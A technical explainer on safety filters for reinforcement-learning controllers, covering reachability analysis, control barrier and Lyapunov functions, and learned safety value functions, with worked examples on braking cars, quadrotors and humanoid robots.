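The opponent either drives the system into the failure set or doesn't. Bansal and colleagues describe how the graded score replaces this yes-or-no outcome with a number, which gives a game that standard numerical methods can solve.

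### Letting the learner act until V nears zero

Inside the safe region, the agent can do whatever it likes, as long as it takes the safest action when it reaches the edge. This gives the *least restrictive filter*:

- if V(s) > 0, use the learner's action;
- otherwise, use the safest action, the one that achieves the maximum in the equation for V.

The filter uses only the state, so it works with any learning algorithm, including one that starts with a useless policy. Away from the edge of the safe region, the safest action would be a poor choice. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that controllers derived from V are overcautious because they don't allow V to fall. For the car, this would mean braking fully at any distance from the wall. Filters usually avoid this by intervening only near the edge, though barrier functions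 offer a smoother solution.

A digital controller also needs a margin. In the first section, one step of coasting took the car from V = +1 to −0.2, and a filter that checks only the current V would allow that step. The filter can avoid this by checking V at the predicted next state, or by taking over as soon as V drops below some ε > 0. Here ε would have to be at least 1.2 m, and more if the learner might accelerate. Shih and colleagues use such a margin to allow for errors from dividing time and space into steps.

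The filter can slow learning down. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) points out that the learner has no information about where the unsafe states are and may keep driving towards them. Control then switches rapidly between the learner and the filter at the edge of the safe region. Many algorithms also need data on the results of their own actions, which they can't collect while the filter is overriding them.

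Their remedy adds a term to the learner's cost that grows without limit as V approaches zero. They tested it in a simulation in which a cart on a one-metre track had to swing a pole upright. With the extra term, the learner mastered the task sooner and the filter intervened less.

### Learning how large the disturbance is

A common objection to worst-case analysis is that the resulting region is too small to be useful. Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that cautious disturbance bounds generally produce a small region, or even an empty one. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and consider random disturbances a more reasonable model. A designer could choose a smaller bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance exceeds it.

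Akametalu and colleagues propose learning the bound from data. At each moment, the agent samples the disturbance in its current state by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration it measures. A Gaussian process, the statistical model SafeMDP used for safety scores, then predicts the disturbance in other states. The new bound extends two standard deviations on either side of this prediction, and the agent uses it to recalculate V.

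If a car's designer first allows for a braking loss of 2 m/s² and later learns from data that 0.5 m/s² is enough, the distance needed to stop from 12 m/s drops from 18 m to 13.1 m. Researchers still use Gaussian processes to build safe regions, for example in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026).

However, the learned bound also depends on assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues list the kernel and a noise model among the things a designer has to supply. The data also come mostly from states the agent has already visited, while the guarantee depends on the edge of the region, which the agent has visited least.

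### Withdrawing trust in the model

A bound that is correct on a single contour of V can be enough to keep the system safe. Akametalu and colleagues prove that for any α ≥ 0, the safest action can keep the system inside the region where V is at least α. The state changes continuously, so it can leave that region only by crossing the contour V = α. If the bound is correct everywhere on one such contour, with α between zero and the agent's current V, the system can't reach the failure set, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

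The reliable contour isn't known, so the agent checks the model as it moves. The 2014 method calculates how far the measured disturbance lies inside the bound, on a scale that is 1 at the centre, 0 at the edge and negative outside. If the result is 0.1 or less, the filter shrinks the permitted region to the contour the agent is on. With a bound of ±2 m/s², a measured disturbance of 1.5 m/s² gives 0.25 and changes nothing, while 1.9 m/s² gives 0.05 and shrinks the region. The region stays that size until the agent calculates a new model.

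*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) replaces this distance with a probability. The method starts with a bound that has a 95% chance of containing the disturbance in any state. As new measurements arrive, the agent recalculates this probability for its current state and switches to the safest action if it falls below a chosen threshold. The learner regains control once the probability recovers, if V is positive.

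The 95% applies to each state separately, and the chance that the bound holds along a whole contour is generally lower. Fisac and colleagues describe a stricter check based on this joint probability, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The version they flew checks only the current state, so its guarantee is only local.

### A quadrotor that learned to fly

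Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors (drones with four rotors) flying between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m apart. In the first experiment, the learner started in mid-air with all its control settings at zero and was supposed to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

The quadrotor immediately went into free fall. When it reached the edge of the safe region, the filter commanded full thrust and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. For a while, the learner got control only in short bursts and achieved little. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the planned path. The filter then intervened only during the steep descents, and the quadrotor did not crash at any point in the flight.

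This experiment used only V and a fixed bound, with the learned bound and the online check switched off. It shows that the basic filter can protect an untrained learner if the bound is adequate.

The second experiment added learning. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a disturbance model and calculated a new safe region, which took about two seconds. The new region was too large, and the quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the learned bound, but the check kept it away from the floor. A model based on 20 seconds of data gave a region between the first two in size, and the check didn't have to intervene again.

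The first learned region had also been too large in 2014, and the check had to shrink it several times. Learning the bound can make the region more useful, but these flights suggest that it isn't safe without a check.

In 2014, the team gave a quadrotor a disturbance bound ten times smaller than its previous starting bound. It hit the ground twice with the ordinary filter. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest V and calculated a better model there. The measured disturbance exceeded the bound from the start, so the theorem didn't apply, but the retreat still prevented a crash.

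In the 2017 paper, the team switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into a flight. The quadrotor without the check hit the ground repeatedly, even though its bound of ±2 m/s² was ample for normal flight. The quadrotor with the check avoided the area for the rest of the flight.

The check depends on early signs of a disturbance, which were present here because the fan's airflow grew stronger towards the floor. A strong gust that began when the drone was already close to the ground might leave no time to react. The theory also assumes that the disturbance varies smoothly from state to state, much as SafeMDP assumes for its safety score.

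Fisac and colleagues also assume that the disturbance doesn't depend on the agent's action. Shih and colleagues object that robot arms easily violate this assumption. If an arm picks up a heavy object, for example, the same motor command produces less acceleration, and the error grows with the command.

These were also simple control problems. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a separate controller kept it level, so the model in the 2017 paper needed only altitude and vertical speed. The reported comparisons appear to come from single flights.

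### A trillion cells

The team had a good reason to use so few variables. The standard method divides each state variable into steps and stores V for every combination, so each additional variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, the requirements are:

| State variables | Grid cells | Memory for V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
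| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million TB |

Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six variables, and Derajić puts the usual limit at five or six. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve, for its position, orientation and the rates at which they change. A coarser grid reduces the computation, but it makes the edge of the safe region less precise.

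Small problems can now be solved much faster. Shih and colleagues cite earlier work in which a four-variable system took three days. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-variable pursuit problem in 0.22 seconds on one workstation graphics card, using 51 points per variable. With 31 points per variable, it took 16 milliseconds. A three-variable problem with 101 points per variable took about a tenth of a second.

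At that last speed, around 10 million cells a second, a trillion cells would take more than a day. The grid would also need 200 times the card's 20 GB of memory. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains and write that "we only move the constants."

Their speed may still help with the objection that worst-case regions are too small. A robot that can recalculate V many times a second can use a tighter bound for current conditions and update it as they change, instead of one bound that covers every road surface or wind it might meet on a mission. The robot still has to estimate those conditions correctly. Weekly and Bayen leave testing such a filter on a robot to future work.

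For larger systems, engineers look for ways to split the problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that divides some systems into smaller parts and still gives the exact answer, even if the parts share variables or controls. If a ten-variable system splits into two parts with four variables and one with two, the grid shrinks from 10²⁰ cells to about 200 million. Researchers have applied the method to a ten-variable quadrotor model, but many systems don't split this way.

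When an exact split isn't possible, an engineer can remove a variable from the grid and treat it as another disturbance. With 100 points per variable, this makes the grid 100 times smaller and keeps the guarantee. But the calculation then allows that variable to take its worst value at every moment, which might never happen in the real system, so the calculated safe region is usually smaller than the true one.

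## Barrier and Lyapunov functions: keeping the state inside the region

Reachability analysis finds the whole safe region, but for most robots the grid is too large to compute. A *barrier function* B(s) takes less computation. It is zero or above on some part of the safe region, and a controller can use its rate of change to check whether the next action could take the state out of that part. This check doesn't need a grid, but finding a formula for B is hard.

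### A limit on how fast the margin can shrink

A region is *forward invariant* under a controller if a state that starts inside never leaves. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the mathematics to Nagumo's work in the 1940s. Nagumo proved that, for a function B of the state, the region where B ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when B is not decreasing over time at any point on the region's edge, provided that B has a non-zero slope there.

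This theorem leaves open what a controller should do before it reaches the edge. Early barrier methods never let B fall, so they would make a car brake fully at any distance from the wall. The modern condition lets B fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

dB/dt ≥ −αB,

where the designer chooses the rate α > 0. The proof that this keeps the state inside takes two lines. By the product rule,

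d/dt ( e^(αt) B ) = e^(αt) ( dB/dt + αB ) ≥ 0,

so e^(αt) B never drops below its starting value B₀. Therefore B(t) ≥ e^(−αt) B₀, which is zero or above if B₀ is. With α = 1 per second, B can lose at most 63% of its value in a second, however reckless the learner is.

For an agent that acts in steps, the condition is

B(s′) ≥ ρB(s), with ρ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, B is at least ρᵗB₀, so it still can't become negative. Setting ρ = 0 allows any step that ends inside the region, and setting ρ = 1 forbids any decrease in B.

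### Braking a little, early

For the car that can brake at 6 m/s², the safety value d − v²/12 is also a barrier function. As before, it changes at a rate of −v + vu/6 when the driver brakes at u m/s². Suppose the car is 7 m from the wall at 6 m/s. Then B = 7 − 3 = 4, and with α = 1 the condition is −6 + u ≥ −4. The driver must brake at 2 m/s² or more. At the same speed but other distances, the limits are:

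| Distance to wall | B | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 9 | none, and the car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² |
| 9 m | 6 | none, but the car may not accelerate |
| 7 m | 4 | at least 2 m/s² |
| 5 m | 2 | at least 4 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0 | 6 m/s², the most the brakes can do |

If the driver never brakes and a filter applies only the braking the condition requires, braking starts at 2 m/s², peaks at about 3.2 m/s² a second later and then eases as the car creeps towards the wall. The least restrictive filter from reachability analysis would let the car coast another 4 m and then brake at the full 6 m/s². A higher α makes the barrier filter brake later and harder. At α = 1.5, the car at 7 m could still coast.

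### The closest allowed action

The usual filter changes the learner's action as little as possible. If the learner proposes u_L, the filter applies the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dB/dt ≥ −αB.

In many machines, forces and torques enter dB/dt linearly, so the condition has the form a·u ≥ b. The filter then keeps u_L if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise applies

u = u_L + (b − a·u_L) a / ‖a‖².

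For the car at 7 m, a = 1 and b = 2. A proposal to brake at 3 m/s² goes through unchanged, and a proposal to coast becomes braking at 2 m/s².

With more than one control, the filter corrects only the dangerous part of an action. Suppose a robot controls its own velocity and is half a metre west of a pillar. The proposed action is to move east at 2 m/s and north at 1 m/s. With B as the clearance and α = 1, the robot may approach the pillar at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces the eastward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the northward speed unchanged.

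But if the goal is directly behind the pillar, the robot proposes only eastward motion. The filter slows it to a stop in front of the pillar, where it stays stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and trajectories that grow without bound. Forward invariance keeps the robot out of the failure set but doesn't ensure that it finishes its task.

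Ames, Coogan and colleagues list applications of barrier functions in cars, quadrotors and walking robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on an F-16 test jet.

### Why distance alone doesn't work

The car's safety score, d, doesn't work as the barrier function. If B = d, then dB/dt = −v, which doesn't include the braking force. With α = 1, the condition becomes v ≤ d, which the driver's current action can't affect.

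The condition can be too strict or too loose. At 5 m and 6 m/s, it fails for every action, although the car needs only 3 m to stop. At 21 m and 20 m/s, it holds for every action, even full acceleration, although the car needs 33 m to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that a filter can't enforce such a constraint even with unlimited actuation.

Most safety constraints in robotics concern positions, while motors produce forces, so the problem is common. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the *exponential barrier function*, which turns the condition on distance into a new function. Here that is d − v, whose rate of change does depend on braking. Applying the barrier condition to it, again with rate 1, gives

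u ≥ 2v − d.

This would be enough if the brakes were unlimited. For the car at 21 m and 20 m/s, it requires braking at 19 m/s², about three times what the brakes can do. Requiring v ≤ 0.3d is more cautious. Staying at that limit takes braking of 0.3v, which the brakes can provide at speeds up to 20 m/s. But at 20 m/s the car must stay at least 67 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

### The search for a valid barrier function

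The main objection to barrier functions is that a valid one is hard to find. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) lists this difficulty among the method's limitations, and adds that designers don't know in advance how large the safe region could be. When motors or brakes are limited, a plausible formula may leave the filter with no allowed action in some states.

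Ames, Coogan and colleagues state a theorem that if some controller can keep the state inside a closed, bounded region with a smooth edge, then the function that defines the region is a barrier function on it. The allowed states often don't form such a region, so the designer has to find a smaller region inside them that does.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) derived barrier functions by hand for two driving tasks. Their first cruise controller had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car in front. It kept the gap in simulation, but its braking and acceleration exceeded the limits for comfort because the barrier function didn't account for them. They then derived functions that included the force limits. The function for keeping a car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane is the remaining distance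 to that limit minus the square of the sideways speed over twice the maximum sideways acceleration, which is the same formula as for the braking car, applied to sideways motion. They left the general problem open for scores, like distance, that the action affects only indirectly.

Researchers have since proposed several replies. One is to build the function from a known evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. Ames, Coogan and colleagues set

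B(s) = min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ),

where the states sₜ follow from s under the manoeuvre. The min-reward function of Hans and colleagues works in the same way. The resulting region respects the actuator limits because the manoeuvre does. A poor manoeuvre only makes it smaller. If the car's emergency manoeuvre brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6, B at 7 m and 6 m/s is 2.5 instead of 4. The filter also needs the slopes of B, which become expensive to compute as the number of state variables grows.

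For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for a polynomial barrier function and prove the required inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify a region in which the filter always has an allowed action, and that identify conflicts no choice of rate can resolve. One example is the double integrator, which has the same equations of motion as the braking car.

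### When the model is wrong

The filter calculates dB/dt from a model, so an error in the model can let the state leave the safe region. The barrier condition offers some protection, because when B is negative, −αB is positive and B must rise, which moves the state back toward the region. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays inside a slightly larger region than the intended one. A designer can therefore leave a margin between the edge of the intended region and anything dangerous.

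This protection also depends on spare control capacity. At 10 m and 12 m/s, where B = −2, the condition would require the car to brake at 7 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

If the agent has to learn the model, its safety filter can allow for the model's measured errors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, compare the predicted value of B(s′) − ρB(s) with the actual one after every step. If 95% of recent errors were below 0.3, the filter accepts only actions with a predicted value of at least 0.3. This margin changes as new errors come in. They tested the method in simulation on a cart with a pole and on a quadrotor. The guarantee is a probability for each step, so at 95% the true value could fall short of the condition on 50 steps out of a thousand. A single shortfall far from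 the edge of the safe region only brings the state closer to the edge faster than planned, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

### Lyapunov functions and the pendulum that never fell

A *Lyapunov function* W(s) is an older tool for proving that a system settles at a goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with W ≤ c lowers W, then the system stays in the region where W ≤ c and eventually reaches the goal. This condition is stricter than that for a barrier function, under which the state can move anywhere within the region.

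In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and two colleagues (2017) used Lyapunov functions to expand a certified region during learning. Three of the four had previously developed SafeMDP, which assumes that the effects of actions are known but the safety scores are not. In the 2017 method, the effects of actions are partly unknown, and failure means leaving the region from which the policy can return to the goal.

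The agent starts with a rough model and a policy that works near the goal. A Gaussian process estimates the model's errors and how uncertain they are. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It improves the policy under the current model, with a penalty for actions that might raise W.
2. It divides the state space into small cells and checks whether W is certain to fall in each one, even in the worst case the model considers plausible. The certified region is the largest one of the form W ≤ c in which every cell passes.
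3. Among the actions whose outcome is certain to lie inside that region, it tries the one with the most uncertain result, using the current policy to get there and back.
4. It adds the measurement to the model.

Suppose W is 4 in some cell and the allowance for the size of the cell is 0.1. The cell passes only if the upper end of the model's prediction for W after the next step is below 3.9. A prediction of 3.5 ± 0.5 has an upper end of 4.0, so the cell fails. After more measurements, the prediction narrows to 3.5 ± 0.3, and the cell passes with an upper end of 3.8. Until then, this one cell keeps c below 4, which limits the certified region in every direction, even where the model is already accurate. The shape of W therefore limits how much of the safe region the method can certify.

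Finding W is also a problem, but reinforcement learning can supply a candidate. If every step spent away from the goal incurs a penalty, the total penalty still to come falls as the agent approaches the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this total as W.

Their test was a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor couldn't stop it from falling. The initial model assumed too little mass and no friction, and the policy designed for it was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy performed far better, and its certified region was larger and lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during training. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, a 2016 forerunner, showed that a region computed from the wrong model alone included states from which the pendulum falls.

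The theorem assumes that the model's error bars are correct everywhere at once and that a known constant limits how fast the dynamics can vary. The experiment, as with SafeMDP, used narrower error bars that give high confidence only for each state separately. As in reachability analysis, the number of cells to check also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the pendulum in the experiment has only two.

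### Replacing unsafe actions during training

A filter can protect the agent during training, after training, or both. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ways of doing this during training. Each relies on a function that returns 1 if a program has verified an action as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

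For the car at 7 m and 6 m/s, the verified actions might be braking at 2 to 6 m/s². If the learner proposes to coast, *action projection* applies the closest verified action, braking at 2 m/s², as a barrier filter does. *Action replacement* applies a random verified action or one from a backup controller, perhaps full braking. *Action masking* restricts the learner to the verified range before it chooses.

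All three methods kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe throughout. Replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms, although it ignores the action the learner chose. Reducing the reward each time the safety check intervened improved training further. Both tasks were small stabilisation problems, and Krasowski and colleagues stress that the guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do.

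As in reachability analysis, planning for the worst case makes the check reject many harmless actions. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small real drone through a narrowing laboratory canyon, where air bounced back off the walls. Their method predicted disturbances from recent flight data and allowed for three standard deviations on either side, instead of assuming a fixed worst case. When an action failed the check, a conventional controller took over for that step. The team reports that the learned bounds restricted training less without compromising safety. However, the learner was only trained to imitate the conventional controller, which is easier than discovering a new way to fly. The method also doesn't cover sudden events such as a person pushing the drone.

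### Can the filter come off afterwards?

A filter on a humanoid robot has to work with noisy state estimates and little computing time. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters actions only during training in simulation, aiming to teach the policy to do without the filter later.

Filtering alone doesn't teach this, so they add a term to the reward:

min( a·u_L − b, 0 ) + exp( −‖u_L − u‖²/σ² ) − 1.

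The first part is negative if the learner's proposal u_L breaks the barrier condition. It is −2 for the car that proposes to coast at 7 m. The second part falls towards −1 as the gap between the proposal and the filtered action u widens, and σ sets how quickly. The agent experiences the results of the safe action but loses reward because its proposal needed correction.

They tested the combination on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

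| Used in training | Filter on afterwards | Filter off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training. It had probably learned to rely on the filter's corrections, since its mistakes never led to a collision.

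The reward term accounts for most of the improvement. With the filter off, the combination beats the reward term alone by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The lead grew to 4.1 points when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Training with the filter also converged faster and avoided collisions.

Even for the combination, removing the filter raises failures from about 10 in 1,000 to 73. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a box, but not for one that works near people.

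The team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For obstacles, B was the clearance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. For stairs, it was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so that the robot wouldn't catch its toe. With no filter running, the real robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It climbed steps 30 cm high without a camera view of them, while a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled.

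These demonstrations come without failure rates, and the theory behind them covers a much simpler machine. Clearance is a valid barrier function only if the robot can set its velocity directly, as in the pillar example, but a walking humanoid takes time to slow down. Even for the simpler machine, the theorem allows B to fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the time step gets smaller.

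### A learned backup policy for a ten-variable drone

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the filter on permanently and try to make it less restrictive. Their method, PS2-RL, builds its barrier function from a backup policy, as in the evasive-manoeuvre construction, but trains the backup policy with reinforcement learning.

The designer first certifies a small *base set* around a steady condition, such as hovering, with a simple controller that keeps the drone there. The backup policy then learns to reach the base set. Its reward is βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, if it arrives after N steps without a failure, and zero if it fails. The quickest safe route therefore gets the highest reward.

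During operation, the filter simulates the backup policy for a fixed time T from the current state. The barrier function is

B(s) = min( lowest safety score on the way, margin inside the base set at time T ).

If B is zero or above, the drone has a safe way home. The simulation checks the neural network backup policy from each state, so nobody has to prove that the policy is a good one.

Finally, the task policy trains with the filter as its last layer. The learning algorithm can calculate how changes to the network affect the filtered action, so the policy learns to perform well within the limits.

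Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3 m ceiling, so following the path exactly would have broken the safety rule. The results cover ten training runs with 1,000 test flights each:

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
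| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| CBF-RL with its filter kept on | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. The difference was larger near the ceiling, where the figures were 69% and 36%. The comparison with CBF-RL is less informative, because Yun and colleagues gave it a barrier function that could use the drone's thrust, but not its rotation, to stay below the ceiling.

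They also tried removing the filter after training, and no flight stayed safe. When they added it only after training, every flight was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than with the filter in place throughout. This is presumably because the policy had never trained with the filter and kept choosing manoeuvres that the filter had to alter.

The method avoids a grid over all the state variables, so the computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially with their number. Training the task policy took about 13 hours on one graphics card, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. In a simpler driving task with three state variables and a longer T, the certified region covered 98% of the safe region that reachability analysis found on the slice that was compared.

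The guarantee requires a known model without random effects, a certified base set and a starting state inside the certified region. The filter also checks the simulated route only at a finite number of moments, so the time steps must be short enough that the route cannot become unsafe between checks. All the flights were simulated with the same equations that the filter used. Those equations leave out gusts and worn propellers, which a real drone would have to handle.

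## Since 2019: safety value functions learned by neural networks

The filter of Yun and colleagues needs no grid, but it needs a model that can simulate the backup policy, and many robots don't have a reliable model. Since 2019, researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate the safety value function V from experience. Each training sample consists of a state, the action taken, the safety score and the next state, so the designer doesn't have to write down the equations of motion.

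### Why ordinary Q-learning failed

Q-learning repeatedly moves each value estimate towards the right-hand side of an equation that the true values satisfy. For ordinary returns, the discount factor shrinks the errors as the updates are repeated, so the effect of a bad initial guess fades. The safety equation from reachability analysis, V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }, has no discount factor, so errors in the initial guess can persist.

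The car parked 2 m from the wall can stay there for ever, so the true value of that state is 2. If the network's first estimate is −3, the update gives min{2, −3} = −3, and the estimate never improves. Every number up to 2 satisfies the equation. A grid method avoids the false solutions by starting V at l. A neural network can't rely on this, because an update for one state also changes its estimates for others and can push them too low.

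Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by mixing in some of the current score:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

At γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate moves from −3 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.5, then to −2.05. Its error falls from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05 as the estimate converges to 2.

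The same thing happens in every state. Suppose two estimates of V differ by at most ε in any state. Their best next values also differ by at most ε, because taking a maximum can't enlarge the gap. Taking the minimum with the same l(s) can't enlarge it either. The update then multiplies the result by γ and adds (1 − γ) l(s), which is the same for both estimates, so they end up differing by at most γε. This makes the update a *contraction*, which means it has exactly one solution and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.

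For learning, the equation takes a form that scores actions:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

A filter can evaluate Q for a proposed action without predicting the next state. Fisac's team checked the learned values against exact solutions for small problems, then learned safe regions for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, whereas grid methods had handled about six.

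### A doomed state with a positive value

As a side effect, the repair makes states from which failure is unavoidable look safer than they are. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the value of such a state includes the chance that the episode ends before the failure.

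Suppose the best available path has scores of 10, 5 and then −1 for ever. The true value of all three states is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are:

- third state: −1
- second state: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4
- first state: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = +0.64

A filter with its threshold at zero would let the agent enter the first state, even though failure is unavoidable from there. With γ = 0.99, the first state's value is −0.83, which has the correct sign.

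Because V is never higher than l, mixing in some of l can only raise V. The exact solution of the discounted equation can therefore label a doomed state safe, but never the reverse.

The effect is large for the car from the first section, which travels at 12 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² and chooses an action ten times a second. The table gives the shortest distance from the wall that counts as safe under the discounted value, and the speed at which a car that starts there and brakes fully would hit the wall. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to remove 99% of an initial error.

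| γ | Shortest distance labelled safe | Impact speed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.3 m | 8.3 m/s | 44 |
| 0.99 | 11.2 m | 3.1 m/s | 459 |
| 0.999 | 11.9 m | 1.0 m/s | 4,603 |
| Exact value | 12 m | 0 | – |

Raising the discount factor γ makes the learned safety value function more accurate but slows learning. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training.

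The error goes the other way if the agent also has to reach a target. When the episode ends early, the attempt counts as a success only if the agent is already there, so discounting makes the estimate more cautious. Hsu and colleagues prove that the agent can reach the target without failing from every state their discounted value accepts. Yun and colleagues prove that discounting doesn't change which states their backup policy can bring safely to the base set. But such guarantees end when the agent arrives, so the target has to be somewhere it can stay safely.

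### Looking many steps ahead

Learning one step at a time has a second weakness. It takes at least 50 updates for a fall 50 steps away to affect the current estimate, and each update relies on the network's rough guess about the next state.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, train a network to estimate the safety value of a fixed policy from longer stretches of experience. With the sign converted to the convention used here, the training target is

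min{ l(s₀), l(s₁), …, l(sₙ₋₁), V(sₙ) }.

The number of steps n is random and equals k with probability (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. Its average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. With probability 1 − δⁿ, the target leaves out the network's estimate V(sₙ) and uses only the observed scores.

They prove that this update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and that its solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. Each round multiplies the error by the average of δⁿ, which is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99. The discounted equation reduces the error by only 1% per round at γ = 0.99. In the example with scores of 10, 5 and −1, the first state's value is −0.998 instead of −0.83. The remaining error is still optimistic.

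The team tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to keep its balance or avoid a thrown ball. In simulation, each episode began with a random event that pushed the robot towards failure. The table shows how often the network labelled a state safe when a violation followed. The last column shows this rate for a network trained directly on the recorded outcomes, which requires complete episodes.

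| Task | Discounted equation | Chen and colleagues | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Thrown ball, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown ball, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The distortion from discounting probably explains little of this gap. When the team set λ to 0, so that the new method also looked only one step ahead, it mislabelled 47.4% of these states on flat simulated ground, almost as many as with the discounted equation. Slow learning seems to be the main problem, and longer training might narrow the gap.

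On the real robot, a shorter look-ahead worked slightly better for balance, with an error rate of 18.8% at λ = 0.5. The team suggests that noisy sensor readings make long forecasts unreliable. The method only evaluates an existing policy and doesn't produce a safer one.

### Discounting that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the future score without mixing in the current one. In discrete time, their equation for avoiding failure becomes

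V(s) = min{ l(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }.

Multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign, so at γ = 0.9, the path with scores of 10, 5 and −1 gives the first state a value of −0.81, which is correctly negative. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its only solution is negative exactly where failure is unavoidable.

However, the size of V is now a poor measure of the margin of safety. A failure with a score of −1 that is 100 steps away gives a value of −0.00003. For the parked car, the equation becomes V = min{2, 0.9V}, whose only solution is 0. Every safe state also has a value of 0 when the horizon is unlimited. The boundary of the safe region then separates states with a value of 0 from states with values just below 0, so a tiny error in the network can mislabel a state.

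The experiments used a point mass with two state variables and a car with three, both with known equations of motion. The car moves at constant speed and can only steer. For the car, the learned boundary closely matched one calculated on a grid without discounting. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training converges when a neural network represents V.

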